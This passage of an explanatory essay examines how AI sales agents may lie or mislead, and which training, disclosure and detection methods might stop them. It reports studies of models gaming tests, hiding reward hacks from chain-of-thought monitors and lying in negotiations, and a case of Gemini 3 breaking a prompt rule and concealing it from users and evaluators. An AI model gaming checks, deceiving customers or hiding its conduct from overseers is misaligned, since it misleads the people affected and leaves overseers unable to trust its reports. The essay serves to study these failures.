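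Two experiments from 2025, both described in Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), show how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted. In OpenAI's experiment, a monitor looked for cases where a model ended software tests early so that they appeared to pass. The monitor caught 60% of cases when it saw only the model's actions and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

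CICERO's plan was more reliable in one respect than a model's written reasoning, because CICERO always played the last plan it had computed, while written reasoning may leave out whatever settled the answer. Written reasoning may also become less complete. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model was to use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work partly outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

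### Rewarding truth

A developer could reward a model for saying true things, which avoids the question of what the model intends. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argued for this in *Truthful AI* (2021), a year before CICERO appeared. They worried about an AI seller that picks whichever statements are likely to lead to a sale, true or not, and warned that reinforcement learning could produce such falsehoods without the developer's knowledge.

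A developer checks an agent's honesty by comparing its statements with its beliefs, and its truthfulness by comparing its statements with the world. Checking truthfulness avoids having to decide what a machine believes. Evans and colleagues also point out a loophole in rewarding honesty. If a false statement earns a reward and the only check is whether the agent believes it, training can teach the agent to believe it, which they call strategic delusion. The shop's agent would pass an honesty check if it had come to believe that one in five machines floods.

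No system can be right about everything, so Evans and colleagues propose a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that a current AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. An agent would meet the standard if it repeated an obscure error from the manufacturer's manual, but not if it invented a flood rate or repeated one that the shop's records contradict. The standard doesn't depend on whether anyone came to harm, which is often hard to trace, especially when the victim never learns of the deception.

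Somebody still has to judge what is true. Evans and colleagues suggest that some institutions could certify systems before release and others could rule on disputed statements afterwards. They worry that a government or political group could capture these bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda, or that official truth could become fixed. To limit these risks, they would target only egregious falsehoods, let AI systems put forward unconventional theories, and not bind the judges too closely to earlier rulings.

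A more ordinary version of the problem arises in commerce. A judge can check a claim about flooding against repair records, but the shop owns the records and profits from the sale. If customers are the judges, training will reward whatever convinces them, and customers are poor at spotting false claims. Expert judges would do better, but they could check only a small share of conversations and would sometimes disagree.

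### What penalties teach

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google DeepMind's safety report that Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

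During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention its hacks less often.

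If hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Most hacks were therefore still mentioned, but with far fewer of the words a monitor might search for.

OpenAI had seen something similar in 2025. Naru News reports that when researchers penalised a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning, the model cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned the cheating.

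Penalising lies could still be useful despite these results. Google's run penalised the model's description of a shortcut but still rewarded the shortcut itself. A lie to a customer consists of what the agent says, so an agent that stops claiming that one in five machines floods has stopped telling that lie. But a penalty applies only to lies that somebody catches, so training will favour those that go undetected.

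Suppose the shop gives its agent one point for each sale and takes away half a point whenever a checker flags a reply as false. The checker has the repair records but does not know what past customers regret. The figures are invented.

| Reply | Customers who buy | Replies flagged | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of what the warranty covers | 20% | 1% | 0.195 |
| "One in five of these floods the kitchen" (false) | 30% | 90% | −0.150 |
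| "Most people who skip it regret it" (false) | 26% | 5% | 0.235 |

The penalty rules out the flood story, but the claim about regret still earns the highest reward. A penalty above 1.5 points would make the list the best choice. But if the checker also wrongly flagged the list 5% of the time, no penalty would be large enough, because any penalty would lower the expected reward of both replies equally. The size of the penalty therefore matters less than how well the checker separates lies from honest answers. When Williams and colleagues filtered one harmful tactic out of their booking agent's training data, the agent switched to another, much like the shift here from the flood story to the claim about regret.

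The lesson from Google's run applies more directly to an agent's private reasoning. If the shop penalised the agent for writing "I'll frighten her with a flood" in its chain of thought, the agent might well stop writing the sentence but still use the story, and the shop would lose its best evidence of what the agent was doing. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

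Penalising only a model's final reply may still affect its reasoning. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes a task that a model could complete only by cheating, either by altering the program that checked its answer or by reading the answer from it. The researchers penalised the model for mentioning the cheating in its output, then checked whether it also mentioned it less in its chain of thought, which they did not penalise. According to the title, the effect can spread to the chain of thought. But this experiment penalised candour about cheating, so a penalty for false statements, which has the opposite aim, could affect the reasoning differently.

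### Rewarding a separate confession

If a model learns to hide misconduct because admitting it is penalised, rewarding admissions might make the model more open. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tests this idea. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, it receives a further instruction to report on its own answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

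A second model scores the report on honesty alone. The score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the first model loses nothing by confessing. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect a reward and still keep the gains from the offence.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count in brackets after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

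Across tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, not just those that broke an instruction. If so, the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half its answers, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. OpenAI says that nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

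In one test, the researchers deliberately trained the model against a grader it could fool, and used the same grader for the answers and the confessions. The answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the grader, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that holds together. That may not hold for more capable models, which would find it easier to invent a convincing story. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little training data and computation.

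A confession does not prevent a lie, because the shop's agent could tell the flood story, make the sale, and only then report to the shop that the story was false. The shop could use such reports to find out what its training had taught the agent, refund the customer and change the reward. But a dishonest shop could ignore them, and the customer would never see them.

The reports also measure whether the agent followed its instructions. If the shop has told the agent to frighten customers and it does, it has complied and may have nothing to confess. The reports would protect the customer only if honesty towards her were among the policies the agent reports on, whatever the shop writes in the system prompt.

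### Defining deception by its causes

All these methods need some idea of what counts as dishonest. Ward and colleagues (2023) proposed defining deception in causal terms so that developers could train against it. On the usual account, an agent deceives its partner if it intentionally causes the partner to believe something false that the agent does not itself believe. These conditions are easy to state, but intention is difficult to define.

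Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a notion of intention that requires no view about machine minds. They say an agent influences something intentionally if it affects that thing and has an incentive to control it. To apply this to a message $m$, compare it with a plain answer $m_0$ that the agent could have given instead. Let $B_m$ be what the partner believes after hearing $m$, and let $U(m, B)$ be the agent's expected reward from sending $m$ when the partner's beliefs are $B$. In a simple version, the agent uses the partner's beliefs as a means to its reward if

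$$U(m, B_m) > U(m_0, B_{m_0}) \geq U(m, B_{m_0})$$

An agent deceives its partner about a claim if four conditions hold. The agent's message makes the partner believe the claim, the claim is false, and the agent does not believe it. The message also scores better on the agent's objective than the plain answer would, but it would lose that advantage if the partner ended up with the same beliefs the plain answer would have produced.

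In Andon Labs' vending simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 quoted a false price for soda, and a rival supplier matched it. This is a clear case of dishonesty because the model had the true figure. It could have simply asked for a discount. The false price would presumably have gained nothing if it had left the supplier with the same beliefs as a plain request. A researcher could test this by rerunning the negotiation with a supplier whose prices are fixed and seeing whether the model still invents a quote.

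On the available evidence, CICERO's claim that it was on the phone with its girlfriend does not meet this definition of deception. The statement was false, but nobody has shown that CICERO sent it because of what it would gain from being believed. People who object to that result would probably prefer Evans and colleagues' standard of truthfulness, which the message clearly violates.

Some recent experiments come close to measuring these conditions separately. In KnownLieBench, the models knew what the customer was owed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied far more often when it had a business reason to withhold what was owed. This is strong evidence that the incentive drove the lies. Smolin and Wilder's method for estimating how strongly a model believes something could help measure the condition about the agent's beliefs.

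Using the definition in training would be harder, because the developer would have to estimate both the agent's beliefs and what the partner would have believed after a message the agent never sent. Strategic delusion is a problem here too. An agent that has come to believe its own flood story doesn't meet the definition of deception, so a penalty based on that definition wouldn't apply to it.

### Removing the incentive to influence

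Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the agent's incentive to manipulate. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate interference with it can easily do harm. Their examples include people's political beliefs and media tastes. The agent may affect these things, but training should not reward it for doing so.

Suppose the shop decides that what a customer believes about the machine's reliability is delicate. Its agent can affect sales along two paths:

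- Message → belief about reliability → purchase → reward
- Message → payment terms → purchase → reward

During training, the shop calculates each reply's reward as though the customer believed what she would have believed after a default reply, such as the list, so the reply's effect on her beliefs doesn't change the reward. In the notation above, the agent maximises $U(m, B_{m_0})$ instead of $U(m, B_m)$. Farquhar and colleagues call this a path-specific objective.

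| Reply | Ordinary reward | Reward with the belief held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A list of what the warranty covers | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The flood story | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The list, with an offer to pay monthly | 0.23 | 0.23 |

With these invented figures, the flood story no longer gives the agent an advantage, and the agent learns to offer monthly payments. This doesn't require anyone to detect a lie or decide what the customer ought to believe.

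Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the idea with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective, trained as though the person always stays on the path, takes the long way. But it will take the short way if the person falls in for some other reason.

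Likewise, in the shop, an agent trained this way would have no incentive to make a customer afraid of floods. But it could still sell to a customer who was already mistakenly afraid, and it would have no incentive to correct her.

In a second experiment, simulated recommendation systems chose among 10 types of article for 10 types of user. Users became more interested in whatever the systems showed them, so a system rewarded for clicks gains by making users more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Even purely random recommendations shifted users' tastes somewhat.

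Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the agent's unintended effects are harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A language model that learned scare stories from human text might still tell a few even when it no longer had an incentive to.

The method also requires an estimate of what the customer would have believed after a different message. Farquhar and colleagues note that when effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone cannot provide this estimate, so developers must make further assumptions or use a simulation. A simulation good enough to predict a customer's beliefs would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate that customer.

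The greatest difficulty is that a dialogue agent does most of its legitimate work by changing beliefs. If the pump really does tend to fail in the fourth year, the customer would want to know, but with her belief about reliability held fixed, the agent gets no reward for telling her. The method removes the reward for both fair and unfair influence. CICERO's value filter scored messages only through their effect on beliefs, so with beliefs held fixed, every message would score the same.

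Path-specific objectives therefore seem best suited to systems that can be useful in other ways, such as by recommending articles or booking appointments. A shop could also protect a narrower part of the customer's mind, such as her anxiety, and let the agent change her beliefs about pumps. But the shop would then have to decide which influences are unfair, which the method was meant to avoid.

### Written principles

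Developers can also write down how a model should behave, as in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, and train it to follow the document. A written principle can cover situations that no reward designer anticipated, because a capable model can work out how it applies. Unlike a sales target, it can protect the agent's conversation partner as well as its principal.

Such a rule works only if the model follows it when it conflicts with the task. The evidence that models do so is mixed, even for models from these two companies. GPT-5.5 almost never lied to customers in KnownLieBench, but in Anthropic's workplace simulations it often tampered with records for a founder who was misleading his investors. A model may therefore be careful about what it tells customers and still help a user deceive someone else. Claude models have been similarly inconsistent across the refund and vending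 tests.

These results do not isolate the effect of the documents. To measure that, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with the principles and one without, and put both under the same pressure to lie.

*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a model breaking a rule that it had plainly understood. An agent built from an official Google tutorial received an unexpected response from one of its software tools. In its chain of thought, Gemini 3 recognised that a rule in the system prompt applied and it could comply by refusing to continue. It broke the rule anyway, hid this from the user, and reasoned about the concealment and about what an evaluator would be able to see. This is a single case, and the rule was in the prompt, so it does not test principles taught in training. But ambiguous wording did not cause the failure, so a clearer rule would not have prevented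 it.

### Systems without goals

The most radical proposal is to build systems that have no goals of their own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has proposed one called "Scientist AI". Its appeal is roughly that of the shop installing a question-answering system instead of a sales agent. If training rewards the question-answering system only for accurate answers, changing what a customer wants or does earns it no extra reward.

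The owner of a system that only answers truthfully can still use it to pursue a goal. A shop could write eight replies to a customer, ask the system which one would make her most likely to buy, and send that one. The system's answer would be truthful, but the shop would have used it to manipulate her. Hackenburg and colleagues used much the same arrangement in their 2025 political experiments, in which a model that only made predictions helped make two others more persuasive.

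A system without goals would therefore protect customers only if nobody gave it a goal, and a company that wants to sell warranties has good reason to give it one. The shop could make better use of the system by asking it how likely the flood story is to be true before the sales agent uses it. Evans and colleagues similarly suggest that a reliably truthful AI could help people find out which actions are acceptable. When used to check claims, the system would have no sales goal and could check every conversation, but it would still depend on the shop for the repair records.

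## Can an agent that never lies still manipulate?

Suppose the washing machine shop has every claim checked against its repair records, and its agent never says anything false. The agent still chooses which facts to mention, when, and how to word them. In the invented examples below, 4 in 100 machines need a new pump within five years, and customers can buy the warranty at any time during the first two years.

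| Technique | What the agent does | What the customer may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Lists the repairs the warranty covers, but not that the free guarantee already covers them for two years | She has no cover unless she pays |
| Emphasis | Describes a $180 pump repair at length and mentions in half a sentence that few pumps fail | Pumps often fail |
| Timing | Waits until she has paid before saying that she could have bought the warranty later | She has to decide today |
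| Framing | Says that pump failures have doubled, when they rose from 2 in 100 to 4 | The machine is unreliable |
| Implication | Answers "Do the pumps fail?" with "We replaced one this morning" | They fail all the time |

A fact-checker would pass every one of these statements.

### Paltering

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as actively using true statements to create a false impression. In one example, a buyer asks whether a used car has ever had problems. The car failed to start twice last year, but the seller replies that it drives very smoothly and started last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. Lying by omission is more passive, as when the buyer says the car seems perfect and the seller doesn't correct him.

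In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36 to $44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development, which the buyer planned. When the students asked directly about the buyer's plans, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others gave a true but misleading answer that began, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

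| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Misleading truth | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The misleading truth worked about as well as the lie, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer equally until the researchers revealed the plan. The sellers then rated the palterers and the liars as similarly dishonest. Other researchers have disputed data in several papers by Francesca Gino, a co-author of this study, but three of her colleagues say in Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* that she did not help collect the data for this experiment.

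Other research supports the finding that people condemn lying and misleading about equally. FORRT's *Artful paltering* records a successful replication from 2023, and the 761 participants in *Is lying morally different from misleading?* judged the two largely alike.

People judge their own paltering less harshly than their own lying. In another of Rogers and colleagues' experiments, participants imagined selling the used car for a $1 bonus, with a 30% chance of a sale if they told the truth. When they could raise the chance to 80% by lying, 55% did so. When they could raise it only to 60% by paltering, 71% did, and they rated this option as more ethical. A training penalty for false statements would also push a dialogue agent towards paltering, even though it has no self-image to protect.

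### Language models do this too

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether a goal changes how models present a fixed set of facts. Each of its 160 scenarios contained three facts in favour of a decision and three against it, all true within the scenario. The model had to summarise them for someone facing a choice, such as whether to buy a financial product. In one version, the instructions were only to write a summary that would help the person decide. In the other, they gave the model a role in an institution that wanted, for example, more people to sign up. The instructions never told it to mislead anyone, and it could have met the goal by openly recommending the product.

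The 12 model configurations rarely left facts out. They included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts without the goal and 98.5% with it. With the goal, they put favourable facts before unfavourable ones more often, by about 11 percentage points on average. All 12 also worded the facts more favourably, for instance by describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". A shop that checked only whether its agent had mentioned the drawbacks would have found almost nothing wrong. These scores describe the summaries, so they don't show how much a reader's decision would change.

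The distortion was strongest in scenarios about media, workplaces and finance, and close to zero for most models in legal scenarios. The models can evidently present facts evenly when the setting requires it.

Omission is more common than lying when agents bargain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers in a simulated supply chain avoided revealing what kind of buyer they were in about 47% of their turns and posed as the other kind in only 1 to 4%. Withholding isn't always misleading, since a buyer who doesn't reveal her budget may leave the seller with no false belief.

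It can also be hard to tell a misleading truth from a lie. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the informed bargainers in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments scored close to 1 on the honesty scale, where 1 means "misleading but technically true". A second judge, GLM 5.2, more often gave the same negotiations the score for an outright lie.

### A truthful test that doubles sales

In the examples so far, the partner does not realise how the other side chose its words. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that a seller can profit from selective information even when the buyer understands exactly what the seller is doing. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run to persuade a judge, but the same numbers work for a shop.

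Suppose the shop sells a $60 filter that saves $120 in repairs in homes with hard water and does nothing in other homes. Hard water affects 30% of homes, and customers don't know whether they have it. A customer who thinks she has hard water with probability $p$ expects to gain $120p - 60$ dollars, so she buys only if $p$ is at least 0.5. With no further information, $p$ is 0.3 and nobody buys. If the agent sends everyone an accurate test strip, 30% of customers buy.

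The agent can do better with a strip that changes colour at a lower level of hardness. This strip changes in every home with hard water and also in a fraction $q$ of the others. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability on new evidence, a customer whose strip has changed should believe that

$$P(\text{hard water} \mid \text{change}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7q}$$

This is at least 0.5 when $0.7q$ is at most 0.3, so the agent can set $q$ as high as 3/7. The share of strips that change is then $0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7 = 0.6$, and the same share of customers buy.

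| Per 100 customers | Filters sold | Sold to homes without hard water | Customers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Accurate strip | 30 | 0 | $1,800 |
| Lenient strip | 60 | 30 | $0 |

No strip could sell more than 60 filters, because only 30 homes have hard water and at least half the buyers must have it for the purchase to be worth the risk. The lenient strip sells twice as many filters as the accurate one and leaves customers as a group no better off than if they had never tested their water.

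The result assumes that the customer and the shop agree on the 30%, and that she knows how lenient the strip is, reasons correctly about it and has no other source of information. It also assumes that she buys if the chance is exactly even, though the agent could win over more cautious customers by making the strip very slightly stricter.

Above all, the agent must commit to the strip before it knows anything about her water, and it cannot change the result afterwards. Without that commitment, it would report a colour change to everybody. She would learn nothing from the report, so her estimate would stay at 30% and she wouldn't buy. The scheme is profitable because the agent reports the result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating, including lying, would earn the seller more from a buyer who reasons this well.

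Commitment of this kind exists in medicine, for example, where journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. A shop also fixes its agent's instructions before the conversation starts, but the customer can't see them, so she lacks the knowledge of the test that the model assumes. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, who applied the model to persuasive AI, points to another gap, since listing every possible state of the world is usually impossible in practice.

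It is debatable whether the lenient strip is manipulative. If manipulation must bypass or weaken someone's reasoning, the strip isn't manipulative, because the customer in the model reasons perfectly. It probably is by Klenk's test of carelessness, because the agent chose the strip to increase sales, not to inform her. The strip is more clearly manipulative if a real customer assumes that a strip sold as a hard-water test detects hard water. She would think her water was almost certainly hard when the chance was only 50%, though nobody had told her anything false.

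*Information Bargaining* (2025) argues from simulations with two reasoning models that the seller's advantage also comes partly from moving first. If the customer could announce in advance that she would ignore any inaccurate strip, and stick to it, the shop would have to choose between 30 sales and none. One person chatting with a shop's agent rarely has that power, though a large buyer might.

Developers can train models to persuade in a similar setting. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, rewarded a small Llama model for moving another model's opinion on debate topics, and it became significantly more persuasive. They present this as persuasion through partial disclosure, but the reward did not favour true messages over false ones.

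### When silence counts as bad news

An older result in economics is more reassuring. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who can't lie but can withhold information. They showed that hiding bad news doesn't work if buyers can verify what a seller shows them and are suspicious of whatever the seller leaves out.

Suppose an independent laboratory rates washing machines from 1 to 5 for reliability, and each rating is equally common. The agent can show a machine's certificate or say nothing, but it can't forge one. If it never showed certificates, customers would assume an average rating of 3, so the agent would benefit from showing the 4s and 5s. Customers would then infer that a machine without a certificate was rated 1, 2 or 3 and assume a 2, so the agent would benefit from showing the 3s too. Only the 1s and 2s would then be left, and it would benefit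 from showing the 2s as well. In the end, the agent would withhold only the 1s, and customers would infer that rating from the missing certificate. Economists call this process unravelling.

Unravelling does not help with the lenient strip. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their result still holds if the seller can hide verifiable test results, provided the buyer knows which test the seller ran. A customer who knows that the agent has tested her water, and hears nothing, concludes that the strip did not change. Buyers can therefore infer results that a seller hides, but not information that the seller chose not to collect.

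Even for hidden results, the argument works only if the customer knows that the rating exists and that the agent has it. If the agent might not have the repair figures, she can infer much less from its silence. She also has to notice the omission, which is difficult when the agent is giving her other true and relevant facts.

In Rogers and colleagues' land sale, most sellers failed to treat the buyer's evasive answer as bad news. A buyer who planned to build houses could have said so, which should have made the evasion suspicious. Yet only 8% of the sellers concluded that the plan was commercial. They couldn't verify the buyer's plans, so this was not a full test of unravelling.

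AI partners may be no more suspicious. When only one of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' bargaining agents knew both sides' limits, the other scored between 2.3 and 2.7 out of 4 for credulity, where 3 means that it tends to trust without pushing back. The uninformed agent still got the better price. It usually opened with a demand the other side could not accept, while the informed agent tended to settle. A stubborn opening offer can evidently protect a credulous buyer on price, but it would not help her find out whether the pump is any good.

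### What would an objective need besides honesty?

Carroll and colleagues examine four features that a definition of manipulation might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The strictest approach they discuss counts all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. It would forbid a maths tutor that chooses exercises to change what students believe about maths, which is a tutor's purpose. A usable objective has to separate good influence from bad, and every candidate method for doing so has problems.

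One candidate is disclosing the goal. The shop's agent could start by saying it works for the shop and is rewarded for sales. This would at least rule out covert goals like those in Google DeepMind's experiments. But the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions, and still convicts twice as many people as are guilty.

Openness is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues note that people may be mistaken about how a system works, and that asking them whether it tried to change their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. It is unclear how much the customer would need to know about the agent.

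Complete openness would make ordinary bargaining impossible, because a customer's own agent would have to tell the shop the most she was willing to pay. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training agents to withhold such information while remaining truthful. In a check of 500 replies from each model, the agents trained this way did not misrepresent things more often. Keeping a customer's information private in this way seems a reasonable service to offer. The paper excludes cases where the law requires disclosure, and leaves open where strategic ambiguity becomes deception.

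A developer could instead require the agent to take its partner's interests into account. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. To apply it, the shop has to decide what would have happened otherwise. If it compares the customer's beliefs before and after the chat, and counts any significant change as harm, then learning that pumps rarely fail would harm her. If it asks what she would have believed without the agent, it must guess whether she would have read the manual, talked to a human salesperson or gone to another shop. The shop can reach different verdicts depending on the comparison, and choosing one is partly a judgement about what is good for her.

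Taken literally, this requirement would also stop the agent from holding out for $60 when the shop could afford to accept $50, because the customer would be better off paying less. And it might permit too much, such as using scare stories to sell her a warranty she does need. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) connects this with paternalism, the old problem of when it is right to influence people's choices for their own good.

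Asking the partner herself avoids some of this. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users in advance how much time they want to spend on it next month, or afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The shop could ask customers a year later whether they were glad they had bought the warranty, and whether they would still approve if they saw how the agent had sold it to them. The second question matters because successful manipulation can make people approve of its result. A customer who still believes her machine is likely to flood the kitchen will be glad she bought the warranty.

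These surveys would be slow, and the shop would have a motive to word the questions in its own favour. They could also penalise fair dealing, because few customers would later think well of an agent that refused to lower its price or truthfully told them their old machine wasn't worth repairing.

A less ambitious requirement is to judge the overall impression an agent creates as well as each sentence. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, counts a selective omission as deception if it leaves a materially false impression, but does not count minor errors or answers that are merely incomplete. It does not consider intent, because a transcript can't show what the system intended. The shop could also ask customers after a chat how many machines in a hundred they think will need a new pump. If the answers averaged 30 when the true figure was 4, that would point to a problem with the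 agent even if every sentence had passed the fact-checker.

This seems the most promising addition to honesty, because the shop can compare the impression with its records and the agent can still recommend the warranty. But someone has to decide which false impressions matter. A customer may also wrongly think $60 is the shop's lowest price, and most people would accept that as part of bargaining. The shop could forbid the agent from leaving false impressions about the product but let it keep negotiating limits private.

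Rogers and colleagues found that people judge paltering more harshly when it answers a direct question than when the speaker volunteers it. An agent could therefore be required to answer questions about the product fully, even when the answer might lose the sale. That would not protect customers who don't know what to ask. Rogers and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Schweitzer and Croson in which people negotiated the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, and the buyers who asked no direct questions never learned of the fault. The shop would also need a list, which should be written outside the sales department, of facts that its agent always volunteers, such as the free two-year guarantee.

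## Can disclosure, detection and law protect the partner?

A shop that profits when its AI agent withholds information has little reason to make the agent volunteer it, so customers need protection that does not depend on the shop's goodwill. In 2022, CICERO's developers named two safeguards: laws that require bots to disclose that they are bots, and software that distinguishes machine-written text from human text. Researchers have since tested both, and the EU has made such disclosure compulsory.

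### Does it help to know that it is a machine?

Tannenbaum's *Selling in the Wild* (2026) recounts the most striking evidence for disclosure, a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals by Luo and colleagues. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient human workers. When customers learned before the conversation that the seller was a bot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

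More recent experiments on political persuasion find that labeling a message as AI-written has almost no effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. The researchers told some of them that an AI model wrote it, told others that a human expert did, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it.

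Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested an "AI-generated" label in live conversation. A chatbot working for an invented campaign argued for one of 60 policies with 1,500 adults in the UK. It had instructions to persuade them with facts and not to reveal that goal. People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the campaign's position, and people who saw a prominent label before and during the chat moved 13.1. At least 98% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so people recognised this even without the label.

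Some older studies suggest the opposite. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that people are often less persuaded by text labelled as AI-written than by the same text attributed to a person. In one study it covers, people were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they did not know the source. The conflicting results would make sense if a label matters mainly to people who would otherwise think they were dealing with a human. Today, probably few shoppers who open a chat window on a website think they are talking to a human. The volunteers in Gressel and colleagues' scam experiment did think so, and a label would have told them a great deal, but a real scammer would not supply one.

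An AI agent can disclose that it is an AI and still sell. Tannenbaum's company tested its own sales agent, Javo, in a trial with 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites between May and September 2026. The agent introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant, and revenue per visitor was 10% higher than without an agent. On sites with human chat staff, it turned about as many conversations into sales as they did. The trial had no undisclosed version, so it can't show whether disclosure reduced sales.

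Javo is also a real example of an agent trained on sales outcomes. Part of its training favoured replies after which customers booked, became leads or said they wanted to buy over replies after which they stalled or left. The company also trained it not to make claims missing from the shop's catalogue, and reports that unsupported claims stayed within a limit it had set in advance.

### Telling the partner what the agent wants

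Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. This group moved 6.3 points, about half as far as the others. They argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the different parts of that disclosure. Learning that a chatbot was told to hide its goal may put people off more than learning the goal itself. Participants also had to complete at least two rounds of chat, whereas people who saw such a notice outside the experiment could close the window.

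A shopping experiment gave less encouraging results. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a randomly chosen fifth of the books were "sponsored". The last column of the table shows how accurately people identified the books the system had promoted. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

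| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to promote them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

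The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, but with groups of this size, the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted the sponsored books.

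The two experiments' results may differ because "Sponsored" is a familiar word that doesn't describe how the chatbot will behave. The sponsored books were also picked at random, so readers lost little by choosing one. A customer about to spend 60 dollars on a warranty has more reason to heed a warning, but neither experiment tested a purchase like that.

Any such notice also depends on the company that writes it, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes building a safeguard into the model, which would tell users it is an AI whenever they ask. A company can remove a label from its website more easily than it can retrain a model, but this safeguard works only if the user thinks to ask.

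### Can software recognise machine-written text?

A detector might identify a machine-written message when the sender does not disclose it. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) compared five detectors on texts from US federal agencies and on versions that current AI models had rewritten. Given one human text and one AI text, only one of the five detectors rated the AI text as more machine-like more than 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

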